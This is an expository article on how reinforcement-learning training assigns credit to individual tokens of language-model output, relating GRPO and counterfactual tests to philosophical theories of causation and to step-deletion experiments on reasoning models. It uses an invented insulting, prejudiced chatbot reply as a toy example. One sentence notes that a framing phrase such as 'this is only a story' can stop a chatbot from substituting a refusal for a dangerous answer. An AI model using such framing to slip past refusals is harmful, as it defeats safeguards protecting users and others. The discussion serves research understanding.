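# Joint causation and overdetermination in token-level credit for generated text

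## How credit is assigned to single tokens, and when the usual test fails

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps in a sequence of actions brought about its result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, and language models have made it pressing again. These models write long texts, and training often supplies a single score for the whole text, such as whether the answer was right or the reply was harmful. Researchers want to know which words were responsible for that score. They usually change one word or passage and see whether the result changes. This test works well when one part of the text produced the result on its own. It can mislead when two parts were each enough to produce the result, when a second part would have produced it if the first had not, or when several parts produced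 it only in combination. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, mostly using examples about assassins and rock-throwers.

### One score for a whole text

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. At every position it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) describe this in *VinePPO* as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the old one plus that token. A complete text sampled this way is called a rollout. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives a single outcome reward, for example 1 if a checking program finds that the final answer is correct and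 0 otherwise.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that tokens with good consequences become more likely. Leaving aside the refinements that keep each adjustment small, the update from one rollout is

$$\sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model's probability for the token it wrote, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. The number $c_t$ scales this change. A positive $c_t$ makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this number the token's credit in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*

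Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), fills in $c_t$ in the simplest possible way. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for rollout $i$

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ gets this same number. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token in the two right rollouts gets a credit of about +1.73 and each token in the six wrong ones gets about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

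*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit when the only reward comes at the end. The reward still to come is then the same from every position, and GRPO subtracts the same group average from it everywhere. The algorithm therefore compares rollouts with each other, not tokens within a rollout. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, GRPO penalizes the correct lines as much as the wrong one. In an example from *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026), the filler "Let me think" receives the same credit as the calculation "23+45=68".

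Giving every token in a rollout the same credit is more reasonable than it sounds, because it causes noise more than systematic error. Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO as a version of REINFORCE, an older method whose estimates are right on average but vary a great deal from sample to sample. Filler appears in right and wrong rollouts alike, so over many rollouts the increases and decreases in its probability mostly cancel. A step that really helps appears more often in right rollouts, so it becomes more likely.

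The noise gets worse as texts get longer. Zhang's survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gives a typical length of about 500 tokens for a solution to an easy school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Models that act as agents, using tools over many turns, write even more. In one set-up for repairing software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a failed run, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it. Most of those tokens probably made no difference to the outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a sample of mathematical solutions changed the chance of success little or not at all.

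This creates a demand for token-level credit, which gives each token or short passage its own share of the reward or of the update. Zhang's survey covers January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and includes 69 of the 92 papers screened. Of the 69, 56 propose a way of assigning credit: 21 for reasoning within a single text, 31 wholly or partly for agents, and 4 for several agents working together. The other 13 deal with neighbouring matters such as reward design. Zhang sorts the methods by the size of the unit that receives credit, from single tokens to whole agents, and by how they compute it, whether by sampling continuations, training a second model to predict the outcome, asking a language model to judge, or borrowing from game theory or information theory. Zhang says the boundaries are partly a matter of judgment, so the counts give only a rough idea of the field's size.

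Finer-grained credit may not be worth the time it takes to compute. When Singh and colleagues gave rival methods equal training time on a small model, none of the four finer-grained rewards they tried beat plain GRPO.

### Three ways to test one token

Most of these methods are based on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern form of this idea to the philosopher David Lewis. For text, it means comparing the outcome with the token in place to the outcome with something else there. Zhang warns that this comparison has no definite value until researchers specify what replaces the token and what happens to the rest of the text. They have settled those two points in at least three ways.

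A **fixed-text edit** changes one passage and leaves everything else as written. Khandoga and colleagues split a solution to a question $x$ into its reasoning $r$ and its final answer $a$, replace a passage $s$ of the reasoning with a meaningless placeholder, and measure

$$D(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s}) - \log P(a \mid x, r),$$

where $r_{-s}$ is the reasoning with the placeholder in it. A strongly negative $D(s)$ means that the answer became much less probable. The question here is how far the answer leans on this passage, given the rest of the page. The test is cheap, because the model only has to read the altered text and writes nothing new. But the altered text is an odd object. If the masked line was "23+45=68" and the following line begins "68−10", the number 68 is still there to read, and masking the calculation may do little harm.

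**Regeneration** throws away everything after the change and lets the model write on. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, gives the formula. Keep the text $s_t$ up to the token, put in either the original token $a$ or an alternative $a'$, sample $K$ continuations from each, and subtract one average reward from the other:

$$\text{credit}(a) = \bar{R}_K(s_t, a) - \bar{R}_K(s_t, a').$$

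Here $\bar{R}_K(s_t, a)$ is the average reward of the $K$ texts continued from $a$, and $\bar{R}_K(s_t, a')$ is that of the $K$ texts continued from $a'$. The test estimates how the text would have turned out if the model had written $a'$ at this point and continued as usual. It requires $2K$ new continuations for every token, and the estimates are rough. Matteson focused on tokens where the model gave two choices nearly equal probability, and ran each batch of continuations twice with the same random seeds. Depending on the model and settings, the two runs differed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of comparable cases.

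Both of these are single-change tests in the plain sense. The **change in value** works a little differently, since it names no particular substitute. The value of a partial text is the reward to expect if the model continues from it, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$. With a reward of 1 or 0, this is just the chance of success. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it:

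$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

(At the last token the actual reward takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$.) If the model would have solved the problem 40% of the time before a certain line and solves it 70% of the time after, the line has an advantage of 0.3. The question is whether the line left the model better placed than it was a moment earlier. Since the value before a token already averages over everything the model might write next, the advantage can also be put as

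$$A(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_t)\,\big[V(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t, a')\big],$$

where $V(s_t, a')$ is the value of the text once $a'$ is on the end. In other words, it is the regeneration test averaged over every possible substitute, each weighted by how likely the model was to write it. One consequence is easy to overlook. A token that the model writes almost every time has an advantage close to zero, however much depends on it.

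If the change in value supplies the credits $c_t$, the update is, on average, exactly the one that raises the expected reward fastest. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that this holds even with a single sampled continuation per estimate. Regeneration has this property only if the choice of substitute does not depend on the token under test, and the fixed-text edit is not guaranteed to have it.

### Three arrangements of causes

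Bernstein's *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, a philosophical paper about redundant causes, uses the example of two children throwing rocks at a window to distinguish three situations. These situations carry over to text fairly easily.

In **overdetermination**, two or more causes are present and each is enough on its own to produce the effect. Suppose a forum blocks any comment that contains a swear word, and somebody posts a comment with two. Either word alone would have got the comment blocked.

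In **preemption**, one cause produces the effect and so prevents a backup cause from producing it. Suppose a woman writes to a plumber and gives her phone number in the first line. If she had left it out, she would have noticed when signing off and added it in a postscript. Because the number is in the first line, the plumber can call her and she writes no postscript.

In **joint causation**, the causes produce the effect only together. For example, if a note gives the first half of a locker code in its first line and the second half in its last, the reader needs both lines to open the locker.

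| | Fixed-text edit | Regeneration | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination (two swear words) | No effect for either word | No effect for the later word; for the earlier one, an effect only if the writer might not swear again | All the blame on the earlier word, none on the later |
| Preemption (phone number, postscript in reserve) | Full effect | No effect | Almost nothing: the number was going to appear anyway |
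| Joint causation (two halves of a code) | Full effect for each half | Full effect for each half, unless the writer fills the gap later | Depends on how likely the writer was to get each half right |

Under the fixed-text edit, neither swear word gets any blame for the blocked comment, while each half of the code gets full credit for the open locker. The credits add up to zero in the first case and two in the second, although each case has only one outcome. The tests differ in another way on the phone number. Cutting it from the finished letter leaves the plumber with no number to call, but if the woman continues writing from the cut, she adds the postscript. Both results are correct answers to different questions, and a researcher who runs only one test could easily mistake its answer for the other's.

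Credits based on the change in value always add up to the difference between the initial chance of success and the final result, but they can divide that difference unevenly. Suppose the writer of the locker note has an even chance of remembering each half of the code. The chance of success is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once the first half is written correctly, and 1 once both halves are. The first half gets a credit of 1/4 and the second gets 1/2, although both are equally necessary to open the locker.

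A concealed cause is a part of the text that contributes to the outcome but shows no effect in a single-change test, because other text, either already present or generated after the change, produces the same outcome. Each swear word is a concealed cause under the fixed-text edit, and the phone number is one under regeneration. A clear effect in such a test is therefore more informative than the absence of one. Lewis likewise held that, for causes in general, an effect's dependence on an event is sufficient but not necessary for the event to be a cause.

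The obvious remedy is to change several parts at once, since removing both swear words gets the comment through. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A text of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough, because a hidden cause may have more than one backup. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have the same problem when they switch off one component at a time. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), redundancy is very common inside these networks, and some backup components appear only after the component they replace is switched off.

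The borders between the three arrangements are not perfectly sharp. If the forum's filter stops reading at the first swear word, the later one cannot block the comment, so the case is preemption, even though deleting words one at a time gives the same results as before. Bernstein points out that two rocks break a window more violently than one, so if the exact manner of breaking counts as part of the effect, the rocks are joint causes of it. An outcome reward mostly removes this problem for text, because a blocked comment scores the same whether it contained one swear word or two.

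### Success and failure as mirror images

Which arrangement a text falls under depends on the outcome in question, and success and failure give opposite answers. Write $A$ for "the first half of the code is right" and $B$ for "the second half is right". Then

$$\text{success} = A \text{ and } B, \qquad \text{failure} = (\text{not } A) \text{ or } (\text{not } B).$$

If success needs every part to be right, any one fault is enough for failure. When both halves of the note are right, they jointly cause the locker to open. When both are wrong, the failure is overdetermined, because correcting either half alone still leaves the locker shut. The pattern reverses if a solution contains two independent routes to the answer and either is enough, since the solution then fails only when both routes have faults.

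Engineers have long used this rule. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of faults that would make a system fail, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) treats the corresponding diagram of success as its logical complement. According to SaRS's *Fault / Success Tree Analysis*, part of a reliability manual, either diagram can be converted into the other by turning each event into its opposite and swapping every "and" with an "or".

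In training, a test can therefore work on a model's successes and break down on its failures. Suppose a calculation has ten necessary steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right. About 35% of the solutions succeed, and in those a fixed-text edit that spoils any one step will show that the step mattered. About two in five of the failed solutions contain at least two wrong steps. Correcting one of these steps while leaving the rest as written doesn't change the outcome, so the test doesn't identify any of the wrong steps. The same problem arises with harmful replies when one bad passage is enough to make the whole reply harmful, because a safe reply then needs every passage to be safe.

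The rule assumes that the outcome is all or nothing, as a fault tree does. If the reward gave partial marks for a half-right answer, correcting one fault could raise the reward even while another remained. The rule also assumes that a wrong step stays wrong. Language models sometimes correct a mistake a few lines later, in which case the mistake was never sufficient for failure.

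## Classic puzzles about causes, applied to a three-phrase reply

Philosophers and lawyers have long studied concealed causes using examples of singular causation, in which one particular event causes another, as when this shot killed this man. Suppose two shooters fire at a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, so a test that removes one shot at a time identifies neither as a cause.

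### Lewis's causal chains

In Lewis's 1973 analysis, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. His rule for imagining the second event's absence is to keep the past as it was until just before that event, then let the world run on from there. Without this rule, a falling barometer would count as a cause of the storm, since we could reason that a steady barometer would have meant steady air pressure and therefore no storm.

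Lewis defined causation in terms of chains because an effect need not depend on its cause. As Collins explains in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, a causal chain is a finite series of actual events, each of which depends on the one before it, and one event causes another if such a chain leads from the first to the second.

Chains of dependence identify the cause in one kind of preemption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him. Her partner would have fired if she hadn't, but he holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The death therefore doesn't depend on her shot. It does depend on her bullet in mid-air, because by then her partner has stood down, and the bullet in mid-air depends on her shot. These two steps form a chain from her shot to the death, and no such chain runs from her partner's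 taking aim to the death.

The plumber's letter from the previous section has the same structure. Regeneration starts from the moment of writing, when the postscript was still an unused backup, while a fixed-text edit starts from the finished page, which comes later in the causal chain.

Chains of dependence fail to identify the cause when the backup is still on its way as the effect occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on any stage of her throw, so no chain connects them, and on the 1973 analysis her throw is not a cause. Philosophers call this late preemption, because only the effect itself cuts off the backup.

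Neither of the two bullets counts as a cause, either. Lewis did not think this counted against his account, because he believed people have no clear judgement about such symmetrical cases. A training method can't leave such cases undecided, because it has to assign every token an amount of credit, even if that amount is zero.

Lewis tried another repair in 2000, taking into account when and how the bottle breaks as well as whether it does. If Suzy throws a little earlier or harder, the shattering changes slightly, while small changes to Billy's throw make no difference. This helps little with an outcome reward of 1 or −1, which has no timing or manner to vary.

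### A reply with three phrases

Suppose a chatbot replies to a customer: "You idiot, people from Norland are thieves." (Norland is an invented country.) A judge, who may be a person or another model, marks a reply as harmful if it insults the customer or accuses a whole people of a crime. Call the three phrases

- $A$: "You idiot"
- $B$: "people from Norland"
- $C$: "are thieves"

The verdict is then

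$$H = A \text{ or } (B \text{ and } C).$$

Suppose the reply contains all three phrases, where $A$ is an insult and $B$ and $C$ together make an accusation. Deleting $A$ leaves the accusation, and deleting $B$ or $C$ leaves the insult. The reply is still harmful in each case, so a fixed-text edit shows no effect for any phrase. $B$ and $C$ are joint causes of the accusation, and the accusation and the insult overdetermine the verdict because either is enough to make the reply harmful. Tracing a chain of dependence from $B$ to the verdict also fails, because the accusation depends on $B$ but the verdict does not depend on the accusation while the insult is present.

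Only three of the eight ways to keep or delete the phrases leave an acceptable reply: $B$ alone, $C$ alone, or nothing. To repair the reply, an editor has to delete the insult and at least one half of the accusation.

Four later tests find causes where Lewis's finds none. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed one, called NESS, for cases in which two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the damage. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. Hana Chockler and Halpern had meanwhile proposed a numerical degree of responsibility in 2004. For the reply, the results are:

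| | $A$ (insult) | $B$ ("people from Norland") | $C$ ("are thieves") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one phrase | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lewis's 1973 analysis | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| 2005 definition | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| 2015 definition | Part of two causes | Part of one cause | Part of one cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

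### The four tests, step by step

Under the **NESS** ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and together guarantee the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. The set $\{A\}$ guarantees a harmful verdict and the empty set does not, so the insult $A$ is a cause. The set $\{B, C\}$ also guarantees a harmful verdict, but neither $B$ nor $C$ does so alone, so both are causes.

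The test needs to restrict what counts as a guarantee. Collins describes an older theory of the same form, on which a cause belongs to a minimal set of actual events that suffices for the effect given the laws of nature. That theory can wrongly count by-products as causes. If a chatbot used a certain emoji only when it also insulted someone, the emoji would guarantee a harmful reply and count as a cause, even if the judge ignored emojis.

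**The 2005 definition** avoids this by starting from equations that state what determines what, such as the one for $H$ above. An intervention, written $[X \leftarrow x']$, sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the equations work out the rest. Suppose $X$ actually has the value $x$ and the outcome $H$ occurred. Then $X = x$ is a cause if there is a set $W$ of other variables, with values $w$ that need not be the actual ones, such that for some alternative $x'$

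$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w] \;\text{ gives not-}H.$$

With $X$ back at $x$, the outcome must also still occur if we set only some of the variables in $W$ to $w$, and if we hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values. Finally, the cause must contain no unnecessary parts.

To test the insult, $A$, we delete $B$. The reply is then harmful with $A$ and acceptable without it, so $A$ is a cause. To test $B$, we delete $A$. "People from Norland are thieves" is harmful and "are thieves" is not, so $B$ is a cause. The same argument works for $C$. The safeguard holds in each case because once we restore the phrase under test, the reply is harmful whether or not we restore the other phrase.

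The safeguard exists because of a case with the same form as the reply. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. In fact, the first man loads the gun, the second never fires, and the third kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted the loading as a cause of death because it allowed a hypothetical situation in which the second man fired and the third did not. The 2005 safeguard also requires checking the situation in which only the third man's action changes. The loaded gun kills nobody in that situation, so loading it was not a cause. Likewise, in "You idiot, people from Norland are kind", the mention of Norland is not a cause of the harmful verdict.

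**The 2015 definition** is simpler. We may still hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. Halpern's reason is that an explanation of what happened should rest on what happened, not on an imagined situation in which Billy never threw. The condition becomes

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^{*}] \;\text{ gives not-}H,$$

where $w^{*}$ are the actual values and $X$ may be several variables at once. The separate safeguard is no longer necessary, because it now follows automatically.

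No single phrase in the reply is a cause by itself. If we delete $A$ and hold $B$ and $C$ at their actual values, the accusation remains. Deleting $A$ and $B$ together makes the reply acceptable, and so does deleting $A$ and $C$. Deleting $B$ and $C$ does not, because the insult remains, and deleting all three is more than necessary. The causes are therefore the pair $A$ and $B$ and the pair $A$ and $C$. Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause, and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one. He also proves that every part of a cause under his 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one.

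These pairs are the smallest deletions that would repair the reply. The sets that matter for NESS, $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$, are the smallest fragments that would make a reply harmful. The two lists mirror each other, as success and failure did in the previous section. A trainer might use the pairs to fix this reply, or the NESS sets to learn which content is dangerous.

The 2015 definition also separates joint causation from overdetermination, which the 2005 definition does not. Halpern's example is a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under either definition. If either alone was enough, each is still a cause under the 2005 definition, but only the two together are a cause under the 2015 definition.

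**The degree of responsibility** measures how far the actual situation is from one in which the candidate would have made the difference. It is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. For the insult, deleting $B$ is enough, so $k = 1$ and the responsibility is 1/2. For $B$ or $C$, deleting the insult is enough, so each of them also gets 1/2.

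The same formula applies to elections. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. No single vote decided the result. If seven of her supporters had switched sides, the count would have been 10 to 9, and one more switch would have defeated her. Each supporter therefore has a responsibility of 1/8 for the victory. Under the 2015 definition, each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight supporters is a separate cause of the victory.

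Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They add up to 1½ for the reply and more than 2 for the election, which would matter if a training method used them to divide a fixed reward. A more serious problem is that the insult and the mention of Norland have the same degree of responsibility, although the insult is harmful by itself and the mention is not. A model penalized equally for both might learn to stop mentioning Norland. Shapley values, discussed in a later section, give the insult the largest share.

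### Holding the backup fixed

The 2015 definition handles Suzy and Billy by holding one fact about Billy fixed. The equations need variables for the hits as well as the throws:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits without it, whichever facts we hold fixed.

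The imagined situation is strange because, as Collins points out, Billy's rock flies accurately towards a bottle that is still standing and somehow fails to hit it. Text requires nothing so odd. A fixed-text edit of the plumber's letter holds the backup at its actual value by leaving the postscript unwritten, whereas regeneration holds nothing fixed after the change. The 2015 definition allows either, since it requires only that some choice of what to hold fixed reveal the dependence.

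This explains why fixed-text edits work for preemption but not for overdetermination. Holding the rest of the reply fixed keeps the unwritten postscript out, so it can't hide the effect of the insult. But the accusation is already in the reply, so it stays there and hides that effect.

Holding facts fixed can also produce causes that nobody would accept. In one of Collins's examples, Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, and she notices it and takes cover. If we hold the explosion fixed but remove the planting, Suzy has nothing to notice, does not take cover and is hurt. The test therefore counts Billy's planting the bomb as a cause of her survival.

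A model that corrects its own mistakes presents the same problem. Suppose a slip in line 2 of a calculation leads to a wrong figure in line 3, and also prompts the model to recheck and reach the right answer. If we hold the wrong figure fixed and remove the slip, the recheck disappears and the answer is wrong. The slip is therefore a cause of the correct answer under the 2015 definition, and a training method that followed the definition would reward it. The slip gets no credit under an ordinary test with nothing held fixed, because without it the figure would have been right and so would the answer.

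### Objections to the definitions

**The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause.** If the equations for the bottle mention only the two throws, Suzy and Billy have symmetrical roles, and neither throw is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. The same applies to the reply. Suppose the judge reads from the start and stops at the first offence. The model then needs a variable for whether the judge reached a verdict on the accusation, and its actual value is no. If we hold it at no and delete the insult, the reply becomes acceptable. The insult is now a cause by itself, and neither $B$ nor $C$ is part of a cause.

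Suppose instead that the judge records whether a reply broke only the rule on insults, only the rule on accusations, or both. Here, only the "both" entry is true. If we hold the other two entries at false and delete any one phrase, "both" becomes false. No entry is then true, so the reply counts as acceptable, and each phrase is now a cause by itself. Halpern makes the same change to the forest fire example and argues that this is a virtue, since including the extra variables shows that we care how the fire came about.

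That is reasonable when we know how the outcome came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock propose that a model is adequate only if adding variables would not overturn its verdicts about causes. The simple equation for the reply fails this condition if the judge stops at the first offence. When the judge is another language model, a researcher may not know whether it stops there.

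Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the range of possible values. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, a second dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 definition, the second company is not a cause if the first could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, but it is a cause if the first could also have dumped 50. In text, the corresponding choice is whether the alternative to an insult is silence or a milder remark.

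A **switch** determines which of two routes leads to the same result. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If a causal model has one variable for which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. If the model has a separate variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train did not take the left one. Without the flip, the train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause. A chatbot's opening word could work like the switch if one opening leads to one insult and another leads to a different insult.

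Halpern responds by excluding imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one, such as a train that takes neither track or an explosion without a bomb. But what counts as normal can depend on whether we judge by frequency, morality or law, and some philosophers doubt that any one standard could settle every case.

Checking many combinations can still take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so a proposed set of facts to hold fixed can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding whether a variable is a cause is even harder under the 2005 definition.

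**There may be two concepts of cause.** The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that no single definition can capture everything people mean by "cause", because they use the word for both dependence and production. Dependence means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Production means that a process leads from the cause to the effect. Each of the two bullets produces the effect, though the effect does not depend on either one alone.

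Dependence without production occurs in double prevention. Somebody throws a ball at a window, Billy runs to catch it, and Suzy trips him. The window would not have broken if she hadn't tripped him, but nothing passes from her foot to the glass. Hall holds that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, and Collins explains that this conflicts with treating dependence as sufficient for causation. Suppose a fence would have stopped Billy anyway. The trip and the ball's flight are the same as before, but the window's breaking no longer depends on the trip.

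Double prevention can also occur in text. Suppose the phrase "this is only a story" stops a chatbot from replacing a dangerous answer with a refusal. The harmful outcome depends on that phrase, even though the phrase itself adds nothing harmful.

For training, dependence seems the more useful concept, since an update helps only if it changes what the model would have produced. But dependence within a single text is too narrow a guide. The verdict on this reply does not depend on the accusation because the insult is also present, but the next reply may contain the accusation without an insult, and the verdict could then depend on it.

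### Sequences of actions

These definitions came from examples with a few events. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) applied them to several agents who act in turn and respond to what has happened so far. They argue that the definitions are flawed because they ignore why an agent acted.

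In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of death, because we may hold the poisoned wine fixed, and an antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the bodyguard had chosen the wine.

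Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would alter the outcome. An action in that set counts as a cause only if its agent would still have had the same information after the change. The other actions in the set become background conditions.

For text, this makes the causes depend on the order of the phrases, even though the judge's rule ignores order. A language model generates each phrase based on everything before it, so only the earliest changed phrase in a set can be a cause. If the model would have written the accusation with or without the insult, the pairs $A$ with $B$ and $A$ with $C$ both reduce to $A$, and the insult is the only cause. If the insult comes at the end of the reply instead, the causes are $B$ and $C$.

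Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. For each of five deck sizes, they took 50 games that the chosen team failed to win. With six cards per player, the team made 12 moves in a game. In at least half of these games, the 2015 definition counted two or more moves as parts of causes when, by the researchers' standard, those moves were background conditions. The plain test of dependence, applied to sets of moves, misclassified three or more in the same way. Correcting such errors changed the players' total responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in the most affected games, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility.

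They also extended the degree of responsibility, which does not depend on how many causes a player takes part in. Their version averages a player's share over all the causes. If we treat each phrase of the reply as a player and weight the two pairs equally, the insult has a half share in both pairs, while $B$ and $C$ each have a half share in one. The averages are 1/2 for the insult and 1/4 each for $B$ and $C$. Unlike the original degrees, these distinguish the insult from the two halves of the accusation, and in this case they add up to 1.

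The experiment relied on searching every alternative, and the researchers limited each cause and its background conditions to four moves in total. They also assumed full knowledge of the players' strategies and of the random draws behind each game. A language model's strategy is available, but replaying its random draws may be unreliable, as suggested by the disagreements Matteson found between runs with identical seeds.

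### Sampling instead of searching

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with an average. The 2015 definition requires only that some choice of facts to hold fixed reveal a dependence. Their score, called probabilistic causal impact, measures how often a random choice reveals one. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

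1. Draw a random set of suspects that includes the candidate, and a random set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
2. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values and check that the outcome still occurs.
3. Run it again with the same random noise and different values for the suspects, and check whether the outcome changes.
4. Repeat this many times and average, scaling the result by how often the candidate would be among the suspects.

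Urbaniak and colleagues' main example is a bank that usually checks the credit of men and rejects most women without a check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank turns her down. When they held nothing fixed, her credit scored 0.240 and her gender 0.210. When they sometimes held fixed whether she had failed a credit check, her gender scored higher, at 0.263, and her credit scored 0.199. The second result matches the intuition that a bank that never looked at her credit did not reject her because of it.

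There are seven ways to delete one or more of the three phrases, and three of them make the reply acceptable: deleting $A$ with $B$, $A$ with $C$, or all three. If all seven are equally likely, the insult, $A$, scores 3/7 because it is in all three successful deletions, and $B$ and $C$ score 2/7 each. These scores depend on how many phrases the researcher deletes at once. Deleting one at a time gives every phrase a score of zero, as in the original test. Deleting exactly two at a time gives $A$ a score of 2/3 and $B$ and $C$ 1/3 each.

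In the paper's tests, which allowed an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling reached its limit somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and at 89 it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time. The paper also applies sampling to a simulated epidemic and a working model of house prices.

Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that a rare dependence can take as much computation to find by sampling as by exhaustive search. Suppose a reply consists of ten insults, each enough to make it harmful. Only deleting all ten makes the reply harmless, and a random choice among all possible deletions would do that about once in a thousand tries. Choosing the number of deletions first, with every number from one to ten equally likely, raises the chance to one in ten.

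## Mathematical solutions in which almost any single step can be removed

The correct answer to a mathematical problem can be overdetermined, like the offensiveness of a reply with ten insults. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often derive a result, check it, derive it again by another method and then state it several times. Removing any one of these passages usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a training method that credits a passage only when its removal changes the answer would credit almost nothing.

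### Deleting one step at a time

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured this in four models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's output. Each model wrote three solutions to each of 60 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 harder competition problems from MATH-500. Of the 2,520 solutions, 1,880 were correct. A program split these into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "so", "wait" and "however".

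Truncation keeps the first $k$ steps, makes the model answer at once, and looks for the smallest $k$ that gives the right answer. Leave-one-out deletion removes a single step, keeps all the others and again demands an immediate answer. A step is critical if the answer then becomes wrong. This is a fixed-text edit, and the model has no room to write the missing step again. For the steps they deleted, the critical ones were:

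| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 (0.0%) | 62 of 743 (8.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 (3.1%) | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 (8.9%) | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) |

Overall, 1.8% of steps were critical, and the share was at most 8.9% in any condition. These figures alone do not show that the solutions are overdetermined, because leave-one-out deletion cannot distinguish a concealed cause from an idle step. If a concealed cause is removed, other steps compensate for it, whereas removing an idle step makes no difference whatever else we delete.

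The same experiments show signs of each. The end of a solution usually repeats the answer, and the last 5% of QwQ's steps were enough to recover it every time. The calculation that first produced the answer is a concealed cause, because if we delete it, the result can still be copied from the last line.

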